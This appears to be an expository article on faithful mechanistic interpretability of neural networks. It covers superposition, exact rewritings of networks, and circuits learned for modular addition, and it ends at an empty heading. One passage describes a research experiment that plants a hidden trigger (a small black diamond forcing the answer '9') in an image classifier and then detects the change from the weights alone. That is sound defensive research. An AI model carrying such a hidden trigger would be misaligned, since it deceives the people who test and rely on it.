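# Faithful interpretability: translating what a neural network computes into human terms without changing the network

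## What a faithful translation of a model would be

Faithful interpretability tries to describe what a trained neural network computes in terms a person can understand, without changing the network or losing anything that matters. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal steps by which networks reach their outputs. It is needed because developers design a training process that sets billions of numbers inside the network, but nobody writes down the procedure those numbers carry out. A developer can read every number, run the network on any input, and still not know how it translates a sentence or does addition. No existing method fully explains a large model, and the partial methods differ mostly in what they give up.

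### From text to prediction

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token in a table called the embedding. It then carries one running vector for each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and adds a result back in. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, another table, the unembedding, turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

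The layers in between come in two kinds. Attention layers move information from one position to another, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For position i, a head computes a share Aᵢⱼ for each position j up to and including i, and then adds this vector to the residual stream at i:

O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and V and O are two of the head's matrices. The shares determine which positions the information comes from, and V and O determine which information moves and in what form it arrives.

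MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. A neuron computes a weighted sum of those entries and passes it through a non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the stream. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 pairs of attention and MLP layers.

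The numbers in the tables, the matrices and the neurons' sums are the weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from an input, such as the contents of the residual stream at one layer and position, and they change with the input. The layers make a transformer hard to read. Without them, it could only predict the next token from the current one, so its weights could at best approximate a table of which token tends to follow which (such as "Obama" after "Barack").

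### Why single neurons seldom have one meaning

One way to translate a network is to write down what each neuron detects. This partly works in some image classifiers, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves and little else, but it often fails. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a vision neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and most neurons in language models seem to be of this kind. Attention heads are no better as units of meaning, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

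The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) starts from the hypothesis that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number it can hold that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that uses these directions can store many more features than it has neurons.

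To see when this happens, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

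Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each of its neighbours. The network can filter out a false signal of that size as long as features seldom occur together. But if two features are present and an absent one lies between them, the absent feature registers at 0.62, while the two present ones partly cancel and register at only 0.19 each. Superposition therefore suits rare features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need their own directions, with less interference.

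All of this comes from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the symptom, polysemanticity, as a pervasive challenge in state-of-the-art models. Because the architecture does not supply the units of meaning, anyone translating a network has to find them before describing them.

### The ideal, and why people want it

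A perfect translation would have to meet four demands.

1. The model stays unchanged. The account describes the network that people actually use, and not a more readable one that somebody trained to stand in for it.
2. The account is complete. It covers everything the network does, on every input, including behaviour that no researcher thought to look for.
3. The account is exact. Somebody who followed it with pencil and paper would get what the network gets, and would get it the same way.
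4. A person can understand it.

Each of these conditions is easy to meet alone. A printout of the weights, with the rules for using them, meets the first three perfectly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the central oddity of the field is that researchers know essentially everything about a network's arithmetic and can measure and alter any part of the network with complete precision, yet do not understand it.

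Some reasons for wanting more are practical. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. They also give a scientific reason. A network that predicts protein structure better than any tool people have designed presumably represents something about proteins that people do not know but could learn from a translation.

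The demand for completeness comes mainly from safety. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) points out that people would like to establish claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot do that because it measures average performance on a sample of inputs, while the worry is about the worst case on inputs outside the sample. A complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate, and so a way to talk about everything the model could do. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, but it explains why a translation that covers most of a model could be inadequate, since the missing part may be the part that matters for safety.

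Researchers often compare the task to recovering source code from a compiled program. A compiler turns source code, with its named variables and comments, into a binary, a long string of instructions that a processor can run but hardly anyone can read. Reverse engineers can sometimes work back from the binary to the source code. In the 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah matches the two cases part by part. The weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the program's memory, and the features to its variables. A reverse engineer has no variable names to go on and must first work out which parts of memory form a single variable. Superposition poses a harder version of the same problem.

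The comparison also shows why a translation might be possible. Nobody could understand a program by listing what it does for every input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. The code is a finite description of all that behaviour, just as the weights are a finite description of what the network does. The translation could still be very long. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, evhub (2019) reports that Olah expects the recovered code might be as large as the Linux kernel, but still faithful to the model and understandable by humans.

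The comparison with a compiled program assumes too much in one respect, because the program began as source code that somebody wrote, whereas a neural network never had a readable version.

### Convincing explanations, matching outputs, matching steps

People use "faithful" loosely to refer to three different properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Behavioural fidelity is how well the explanation matches the model's outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness is how well it matches the steps the model takes to produce them.

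In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that plausibility and faithfulness must be kept separate, and they show how easily the two are confused with a hypothetical system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the input. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because a sensible-looking explanation signals a correct answer, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' success cannot measure faithfulness. Users' opinion cannot measure it either, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was true of the model would not need the explanation.

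People still commonly mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and it reads like a report of how they reached the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 papers about such reasoning and found that about a quarter explicitly treat it as an interpretability technique. But even fluent reasoning may not match the model's computation.

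Two procedures can produce the same outputs through different steps. Suppose a device takes a whole number n and returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. It might use a loop that adds each number in turn to a running total, or it might use the formula n(n+1)/2. For n = 10, the loop passes through 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on up to 55. The formula multiplies 10 by 11 and halves the result, which is also 55. Mathematically, the two procedures agree for every n, so an explanation that named the wrong one would still have perfect behavioural fidelity.

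Suppose the loop and the formula each run on a small chip that stores whole numbers only up to 255 and starts again from 0 when a result is too large. Both still give the right answer up to n = 15. At n = 16 the loop correctly returns 136, but the formula, n(n + 1)/2, first has to compute 16 × 17 = 272, which the chip stores as 16, so it returns 8. If a device runs the loop, someone who tests it on every number up to 15 and concludes that it uses the formula will have predicted every answer correctly with a wrong explanation. Testing 16 would reveal the error. Changing the device's internal steps would too, because skipping the step that adds 7 lowers the loop's answer by 7, and the formula has no such step.

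*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) raises the same worry about methods that replace part of a network with a more readable imitation. It uses the textbook example of sorting algorithms, which put a list in order by different procedures. An imitation can closely match the original on ordinary data but use a different mechanism, which may behave differently on unusual data. This is a serious defect in an explanation meant to support claims about untested inputs. How closely the steps must match is partly a choice, since a loop that counts down from n differs from one that counts up only in its running totals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, one of several formal ones, requires a close match with the model's activations at each layer.

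### Would a perfect explanation make the model unnecessary?

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of opaque models must be wrong somewhere. An explanation with perfect fidelity to what the model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the model, and the model would have been interpretable to begin with. An explanation of a truly opaque model therefore departs from it on some inputs, and the user does not know which. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a judge cannot tell whether a particular defendant's case is one of them.

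Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the tool's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce much of the output of one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The simple model summarised the scores but did not show how COMPAS computed them.

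Rudin proposes using models that are readable from the start, which are often about as accurate as black-box models on structured data with meaningful variables. This is sensible advice for a court choosing a tool, but it doesn't help someone who has to understand an existing large language model, and it drops the requirement that the model stay unchanged.

A good reply to the argument about perfect fidelity is that two things can compute the same function even if one is much easier to read. A network with two neurons that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) returns x when x is positive and −x when it is negative, which is the absolute value of x. Olah treats abs(x) as a convenient way of writing down exactly that network. Nothing is lost, and a reader who could make no sense of the weights understands the new version at once. Rudin is right that such an explanation makes the original unnecessary,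 because one could run the explanation instead, but that doesn't show the original was readable. Recovered source code makes an unreadable binary unnecessary in the same way.

Much of the field depends on this reply. Elhage and colleagues, in their 2021 work on transformers, expected the form of a computation that is easiest to understand to differ from the one that runs fastest. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, formalise this idea by holding the function fixed and searching for a way of dividing it into parts that is simpler to describe. To be mechanistically faithful, a rewriting must still follow the steps of the computation. Replacing the loop with the formula does not do this, because it keeps the function but discards the procedure.

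The reply does not prove that a readable form exists for a large network. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that any explanation shorter than the shortest program that computes a function must differ from that function on some inputs. This result resembles Rudin's conclusion but is weaker, because the shortest program may be far smaller than the network. For example, a network with a billion weights might have learned only to compute abs(x). No general procedure can find the length of the shortest program, so we can't use the theorem to work out how much a particular language model could shrink.

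A short version would not necessarily be clear, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that compressing a file does not obviously make its contents easier to understand. The pieces have to mean something to a human reader, and some of a model's concepts might not. They use the term Explanatory Optimism for the belief that humans can understand what matters in such systems. They consider it a precondition for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but offer no argument that it is true.

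### How exact is exact enough

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful interpretation, which they call a "unicorn". They see an interpretation as an approximation, which by definition loses information. They would rather grade how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs. An exact rewriting also needs some tolerance in practice, although it is not an approximation in their sense.

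In the discussion under evhub's post, Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant completely identical inputs and outputs or only capturing the important elements. Gabriel Goh, then a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, answered that faithfulness lies on a spectrum. He said perfect identity is nearly impossible because computers round numbers as they calculate and the rounding varies. The aim was "effectively identical" behaviour, meaning that an interpretable network could replace the original with no effect on its final accuracy. This allows rounding weights up or down and deleting those that make no difference, but Goh ruled out interpretable approximations of the original network.

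The standard is usable but less strict than it sounds. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can make their mistakes on different inputs, and so disagree on 20% of inputs. Comparing outputs case by case would catch this, but it would still accept the formula as an account of the loop if nobody tested a number above 15.

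## Rewriting a network exactly, in another mathematical form

A translation of a very small network, such as the absolute-value network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), can be both exact and readable. We can derive the translation by checking which neurons are on, meaning that their weighted sum is above zero. Two neurons have four on/off combinations, but these two are never both on, and both are off only at x = 0, where the output is 0. The network therefore returns x if x is at least 0 and −x otherwise.

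Exact methods also exist for much larger networks, including language models with tens of billions of weights. But the rewritten form is usually longer than the network or applies to only a single input.

### One linear rule for each region

Take a network made only of MLP layers with ReLU. Each neuron in the first layer divides the possible inputs in two along a flat boundary. On one side it passes on its sum, and on the other it outputs zero, as if someone had deleted its weights. Once we fix which neurons are on throughout the network, every remaining step multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. A chain of such steps collapses into one, so the whole network becomes

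output = Mx + c

where the matrix M and the vector c depend only on the on/off pattern. All inputs with the same pattern get the same linear rule. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* labels each region with a "spline code", a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs with a given code always form a single convex region with flat sides, so in principle one could write down its borders as a list of inequalities.

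The difficulty is the number of regions. A network with N ReLU neurons has 2ᴺ possible codes, which is 1,024 for 10 neurons, about 18 quintillion for 64, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

Many codes can never occur when the neurons have few inputs. If 64 neurons in one layer all take the same single number as input, they can cut the number line in at most 64 places, which makes at most 65 regions, each with one code. With two inputs, they can make at most 2,081 regions. With 64 or more inputs, all 18 quintillion codes can occur, and each neuron in a language model has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

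*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* acknowledges that the regions, which it calls polytopes, are far harder to reason about than directions. It predicts that neighbouring regions have similar linear rules and meanings, so it proposes describing them in groups. This may well be useful, but a description that gives one rule to a whole group is no longer exact.

### The same network as a decision tree

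*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) arranges the regions as a series of yes/no questions. The first questions are whether each neuron in the first layer is on. The answers determine a single matrix that combines the first two layers, so the questions about the second layer also apply directly to the original input. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf with a linear formula. The full tree makes the same on/off decisions as the network, in the same order.

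Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute x² on inputs from −2.5 to 2.5. It used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.3 instead of turning them into zero. Four neurons give a tree with 16 leaves, but many of its questions are redundant. Anyone who knows that x is below −1.16 need not ask whether it is below 0.32. With the redundant questions removed, five rules remain:

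| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This translation is good because it covers every input, including untested ones, and shows the network's mistakes. The boundaries are not symmetrical around zero, so, as Aytekin points out, the network has not learned that x and −x have the same square. For x between about −0.12 and 0.21, it returns negative numbers, which no square can be. At x = 10, far outside the training range, the last rule gives about 32 instead of 100.

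Rewriting a network as a decision tree does not scale, because each additional neuron can double the number of leaves. Aytekin calls the tree for a first layer of 64 neurons "already intractable" before pruning. Even for a toy network that separates two interlocking half-moons of points, the pruned tree has 39 parameters, while the network has 15.

Most language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU. Aytekin treats a smooth curve as infinitely many straight pieces, so a single neuron gives the tree infinitely many branches. The equivalence still holds formally, but Aytekin admits that it might not be useful.

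### Expanding attention into tables of tokens

Attention layers allow a different kind of exact rewriting. Elhage and colleagues (2021) derived it for a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers, leaving out biases, normalisation and token positions to simplify the equations.

Let tⱼ stand for the token at position j, written as a list with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The embedding E turns it into the vector E tⱼ. Each head h then adds its contribution to the residual stream at position i, and the unembedding U turns the total into scores for the next token. Multiplying everything out gives

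scores = U E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (U Oʰ Vʰ E) tⱼ

The first term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer and can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one. Each of the other terms is the path through one head. The bracket contains that head's expanded OV matrix, which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix shows how much attending to a given token raises or lowers each token's score.

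The shares Aʰᵢⱼ come from a second table of the same size. A head has two more matrices, Q and K, and it rates each earlier position j by computing

tᵢᵀ (Eᵀ Qᵀ K E) tⱼ

It then converts the ratings into positive shares that add up to 1. The bracketed expression is the expanded QK matrix, which lists how strongly each token attends to every other token. The two tables restate weights that meant nothing on their own in terms of words.

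Together they describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens with a gap after the first. For example, if "keep" appears earlier and the current token is "in", a head can raise the score of "mind". Many heads mainly copy earlier tokens. A tokenizer may store "Ralph" as one token after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. When the current token is "R", some heads attend to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

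The tables also explain some odd errors. Suppose a head raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK matrix makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV matrix makes "keep" raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". Neither table relates the current token to the next one, so the head must also raise the score of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs in their models. These bugs would be hard to explain from the outputs alone.

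But the expansion is very long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. A model with 12 heads needs two tables per head and one for the direct path, for a total of 62.5 billion entries. If its residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head works with 64, the model has only about 79 million weights.

Information can pass through one of the 12 heads in a layer or skip the layer, so each layer multiplies the number of paths by 13. Two layers have 169 paths, and twelve have about 23 trillion. The attention shares in later layers also depend on what earlier heads did, so the QK tables need expanding too. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads in a row contributed little and could be left out, but leaving them out makes the account approximate.

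The expansion stops at MLP layers because it has to process a sum one piece at a time, and a non-linear function doesn't allow that. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. The paths into a neuron and the paths out of it still have exact descriptions, but the two descriptions can't be multiplied together. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads depend on them, so the expansion covers less than a third of such a model.

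### A linear map for a single input

One way to handle a network's non-linear steps is to fix them at the values they take for one particular input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this for complete language models.

The function Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x) multiplies its input by the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At x = 2 the sigmoid is about 0.88, so Swish returns 1.76. If we hold 0.88 constant, we get a linear rule, "multiply by 0.88", that is exactly right at x = 2. Multiplying by the slope of Swish at that point, 1.09, would instead give 2.18. At x = 1, though, the rule gives 0.88 while Swish gives 0.73, and at x = −2 the rule gives −1.76 while Swish gives −0.24.

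Golden treats the non-linear part of each MLP layer in this way, along with the attention shares and the divisors that normalisation layers use to rescale vectors. What remains is multiplication by fixed matrices, which collapses into

y = Σᵢ Jᵢ xᵢ

Here y is the model's final vector before the unembedding, and each input token has its own matrix Jᵢ. With standard 32-bit arithmetic, the result differs from the model's own by about one part in a million. Golden applied the method, without changing any weights, to models with up to 70 billion parameters from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

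The matrices are partly readable. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", a small Llama 3 model predicts "most". Each matrix has about 9.4 million entries, but a few directions account for most of its effect. When Golden matched these directions to the nearest tokens, the output directions matched tokens such as "most" and "one", and the input directions matched "bridge" and "Marin", along with tokens that had no clear connection to the sentence.

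Golden has to recompute the matrices for every new sentence, because each sentence produces new attention shares and new values in the MLP layers. The matrices change sharply even when the input vectors change only slightly. The map also leaves unexplained much of what an explanation should cover. For example, it incorporates the fact that a head attended to "Marin" but doesn't show why.

The close numerical match on the one input Golden's map was built from also cannot, by itself, show that the map explains anything. For any nonzero input vector x and any output y, the matrix y xᵀ / (xᵀx) maps x to y exactly, whatever process produced y. Golden's map is more informative than this matrix because it comes from the model's own weights and also reproduces the output of each layer.

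*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to relate every input position to every output position. The resulting table has L²D² entries for a text of L tokens and a model with vectors of length D. With vectors of length 768, a single text of 128 tokens needs about 9.7 billion numbers. The paper gives ways to collapse the table into one number per pair of tokens. Memory limited the experiments to models with at most a billion parameters.

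They also tested whether such maps carry over to other inputs. For relations such as profession and workplace ("teacher" and "school"), they averaged the maps from three examples and applied the average to new examples. For most relations, the averaged map matched the model's answers more often than an earlier linear method did, but for some, such as the typical age of people in an occupation, it was close to random guessing. So a map can carry over to similar inputs to some extent, but it is no longer exact.

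### Layers that multiply instead of switching

If the non-linear function is the obstacle, one could build networks with a more convenient one. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each hidden unit and multiplies them together. If the sums are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the unit returns (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), which is x₁² − x₂² for every possible input. No regions or frozen values are necessary. In general, each output of a bilinear layer is a sum over pairs of inputs:

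yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Bₖᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

The table B is a third-order tensor that can be computed directly from the weights. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) contrasts this with ordinary MLP layers, which researchers have treated as irreducible because they are non-linear.

For a single output, B is a square table, and eigendecomposition, a standard technique, rewrites it as a sum of terms of the form λ(v · x)². Each term is the square of the input's component along a direction v, multiplied by a weight λ, so the component's sign doesn't matter. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that a few interpretable directions often account for most of the computation in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They found these directions without collecting activations from a dataset.

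Bilinear networks also seem to learn nearly as well as ordinary ones. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained language models with about 500 million parameters and found that a fully bilinear version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. The extra data was needed because of replacing attention, while replacing the MLP layers made almost no difference. Given several caveats about the comparison, Riggs estimates that the bilinear version is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better.

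But most existing models are not bilinear. Llama 3, for example, also multiplies two weighted sums in its MLP layers, but it first passes one of them through Swish, which rules out the exact formula. Removing Swish would produce a different model that needs its own training, so the method can't translate the models people already use.

For bilinear networks, exact analysis can help detect a hidden behavior without examples that trigger it. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) measure how similar two networks are from their weights alone. In one experiment, they trained a classifier of house-number photographs to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. This worked 96% of the time and barely changed accuracy on normal images. They then scored how clearly several measures separated versions of the network from before and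 after this training. Comparing outputs on normal images scored only 0.09. Their weight-based measure scored 0.24, or 0.43 when they looked only at the output for "9", without needing any images that contained the diamond. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but this requires already knowing about the diamond.

That is encouraging for anyone worried about behaviour that tests miss. However, the experiment used a network with a single bilinear layer, and the largest language model in the study had two attention layers. The experiment also detected a change without showing which components caused it.

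A perfect score on this measure means that two networks compute the same function, up to a positive scaling factor. It doesn't show that they compute it in the same way, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write of verifying identical internal logic. For example, one network might multiply x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂, while another squares x₁ and x₂ separately and subtracts the second square from the first. They would get a perfect score despite taking different steps, like the loop and the formula for adding whole numbers.

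Length is again a problem in deep networks. Each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so twelve layers can reach degree 4,096. For vectors of length 768, the number of entries in the full table for one output would have more than 11,000 digits. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid building such tables by calculating layer by layer, so a computer can compare two deep bilinear networks exactly. But nobody could read the polynomial that either network computes.

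### Why exact accounts are so long

Elhage and colleagues say they understand their one-layer models the way someone might understand a giant linear regression or a large database. No part of the algorithm is a mystery, but the models contain too much information for anyone to keep in mind.

The rewritten form is long because it writes out each use of a shared component separately. One neuron takes part in a huge number of regions, and one attention head in a huge number of paths. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee show that M neurons are enough to represent a decision tree with 2ᴹ leaves, a compression that is undone when a network is turned into a tree.

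Aytekin's reduction from 16 leaves to five shows that some of the length is unnecessary. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) also extracted short programs from some small transformers, each trained on a single artificial task, but left language models to future research. Another line of work, including *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), tries to split a language model's weights into simple parts. There is still little work on exact tensor forms. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) discusses only three substantive works on interpretability, among them bilinear MLPs and *TensorLens*.

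Nobody has found an exact account of a large language model that is short enough to read. Merging similar regions, dropping weak paths or keeping only the largest eigenvalues would shorten one, but each leaves something out, which could include a rule like the one about the black diamond.

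## Small networks that have been explained almost completely

Researchers have come closer to the ideal by accepting small errors and studying much smaller networks that each do a single task. The best-known example adds whole numbers modulo 113. The numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, with 0 following 112, so 100 + 30 gives 17.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one attention layer, one MLP layer and about 226,000 weights to do these sums. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. They then worked out how it computes the answers.

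### Adding by turning around a circle

The embedding places every number on five circles, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w is 360k/113 degrees. The network stores this position as cos(wa) and sin(wa).

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A complete turn leads back to the same point, so 130 and 17 share a position on every circle, and no separate step has to subtract 113. The attention and MLP layers combine the positions of a and b according to two standard trigonometric identities:

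cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the output weights then compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, where the angle is zero or a whole number of turns.

On the circle with k = 14, each step of 1 is a turn of 44.6 degrees. The number 100 has cosine −0.77 and sine 0.64, and 30 has cosine −0.21 and sine −0.98. By the identities, 100 + 30 has cosine 0.79 and sine 0.62. The number 17 has the same cosine and sine, so the answer 17 scores 1.

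One circle is not enough, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost exactly one full turn. The wrong answer 25 therefore scores nearly as high as 17. The other circles separate them:

| Frequency k | Score for 17 | Score for 25 | Score for 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

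No wrong answer totals more than 33. The table counts the five circles equally, but the real network weights some more than others.

### How much of the network this covers

A formula made only of these five waves accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also fitted each of the 512 neurons with a simple single-frequency formula, which explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of them. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged. When the team instead removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

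Replacing the network's scores with the five-wave formula lowered its loss, the penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The waves evidently account for the network's correct predictions. But the formula simplifies the real network, because it leaves out whatever produces the other 5% of the variance.

The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues understand grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. They tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the circuit formed gradually, well before performance on new sums jumped. The jump came while training was removing the memorised answers.

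They described what goes into the MLP layer's neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other.

### The same task, a different method

For *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some of the networks add angles as just described, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm. Others use a different procedure, the Pizza algorithm.

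A Pizza network also places numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint between a and b. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on a 12-hour clock, and the midpoint of every other pair with that sum is on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum by identifying the line.

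This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The weakness shows up in the formula for the scores:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor, which the Clock's formula lacks, shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite points on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network without learned attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network uses several circles, which compensates for the low scores one circle gives when a and b are nearly opposite. It got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

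The algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. The Clock has to multiply, and attention can do this because it multiplies vectors by attention weights that also depend on the input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, each of which two ReLU neurons can compute. When the researchers gradually replaced learned attention with fixed, equal attention, the networks switched sharply from Clock to Pizza.

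Both kinds of network answer every sum correctly, so they are a real example of the problem with the loop and the formula. Many networks use neither method. Among transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed the paper's strict test for circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues left the others for future study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that one abstract algorithm underlies these differing circuits. Even an image-generating model in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) learned periodic features that combine through trigonometric identities, which is some evidence of a common pattern. But a description general enough to fit every network would leave out the particular steps each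 one takes.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

In a Pizza network, the midpoint lies at the angle w(a + b)/2, so the MLP layer has to double that angle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the layer does this.

Each neuron has its own phase φ, an offset around the circle. Apart from a factor that depends on the distance between a and b, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). Its output weight for the answer c is roughly cos(wc + 2φ). The network multiplies the two and adds up the results over all the neurons. If there were infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle, the sum would become an integral:

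∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The network has a finite number of neurons, so it estimates the area under the curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. When a, b and c are all 0, the exact area is 0.67. Eight evenly spaced phases starting from 0 give an estimate of 0.79, and 16 give 0.69.

In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the estimates were off by 3% to 5%. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires. In those networks, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

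They also found that most neurons in these networks carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which was missing from the Pizza explanation. This wave raises the score of the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite, so the networks' overall scores fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. Somebody who looked only at how well the two formulas fit the output would have picked the wrong algorithm.

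### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

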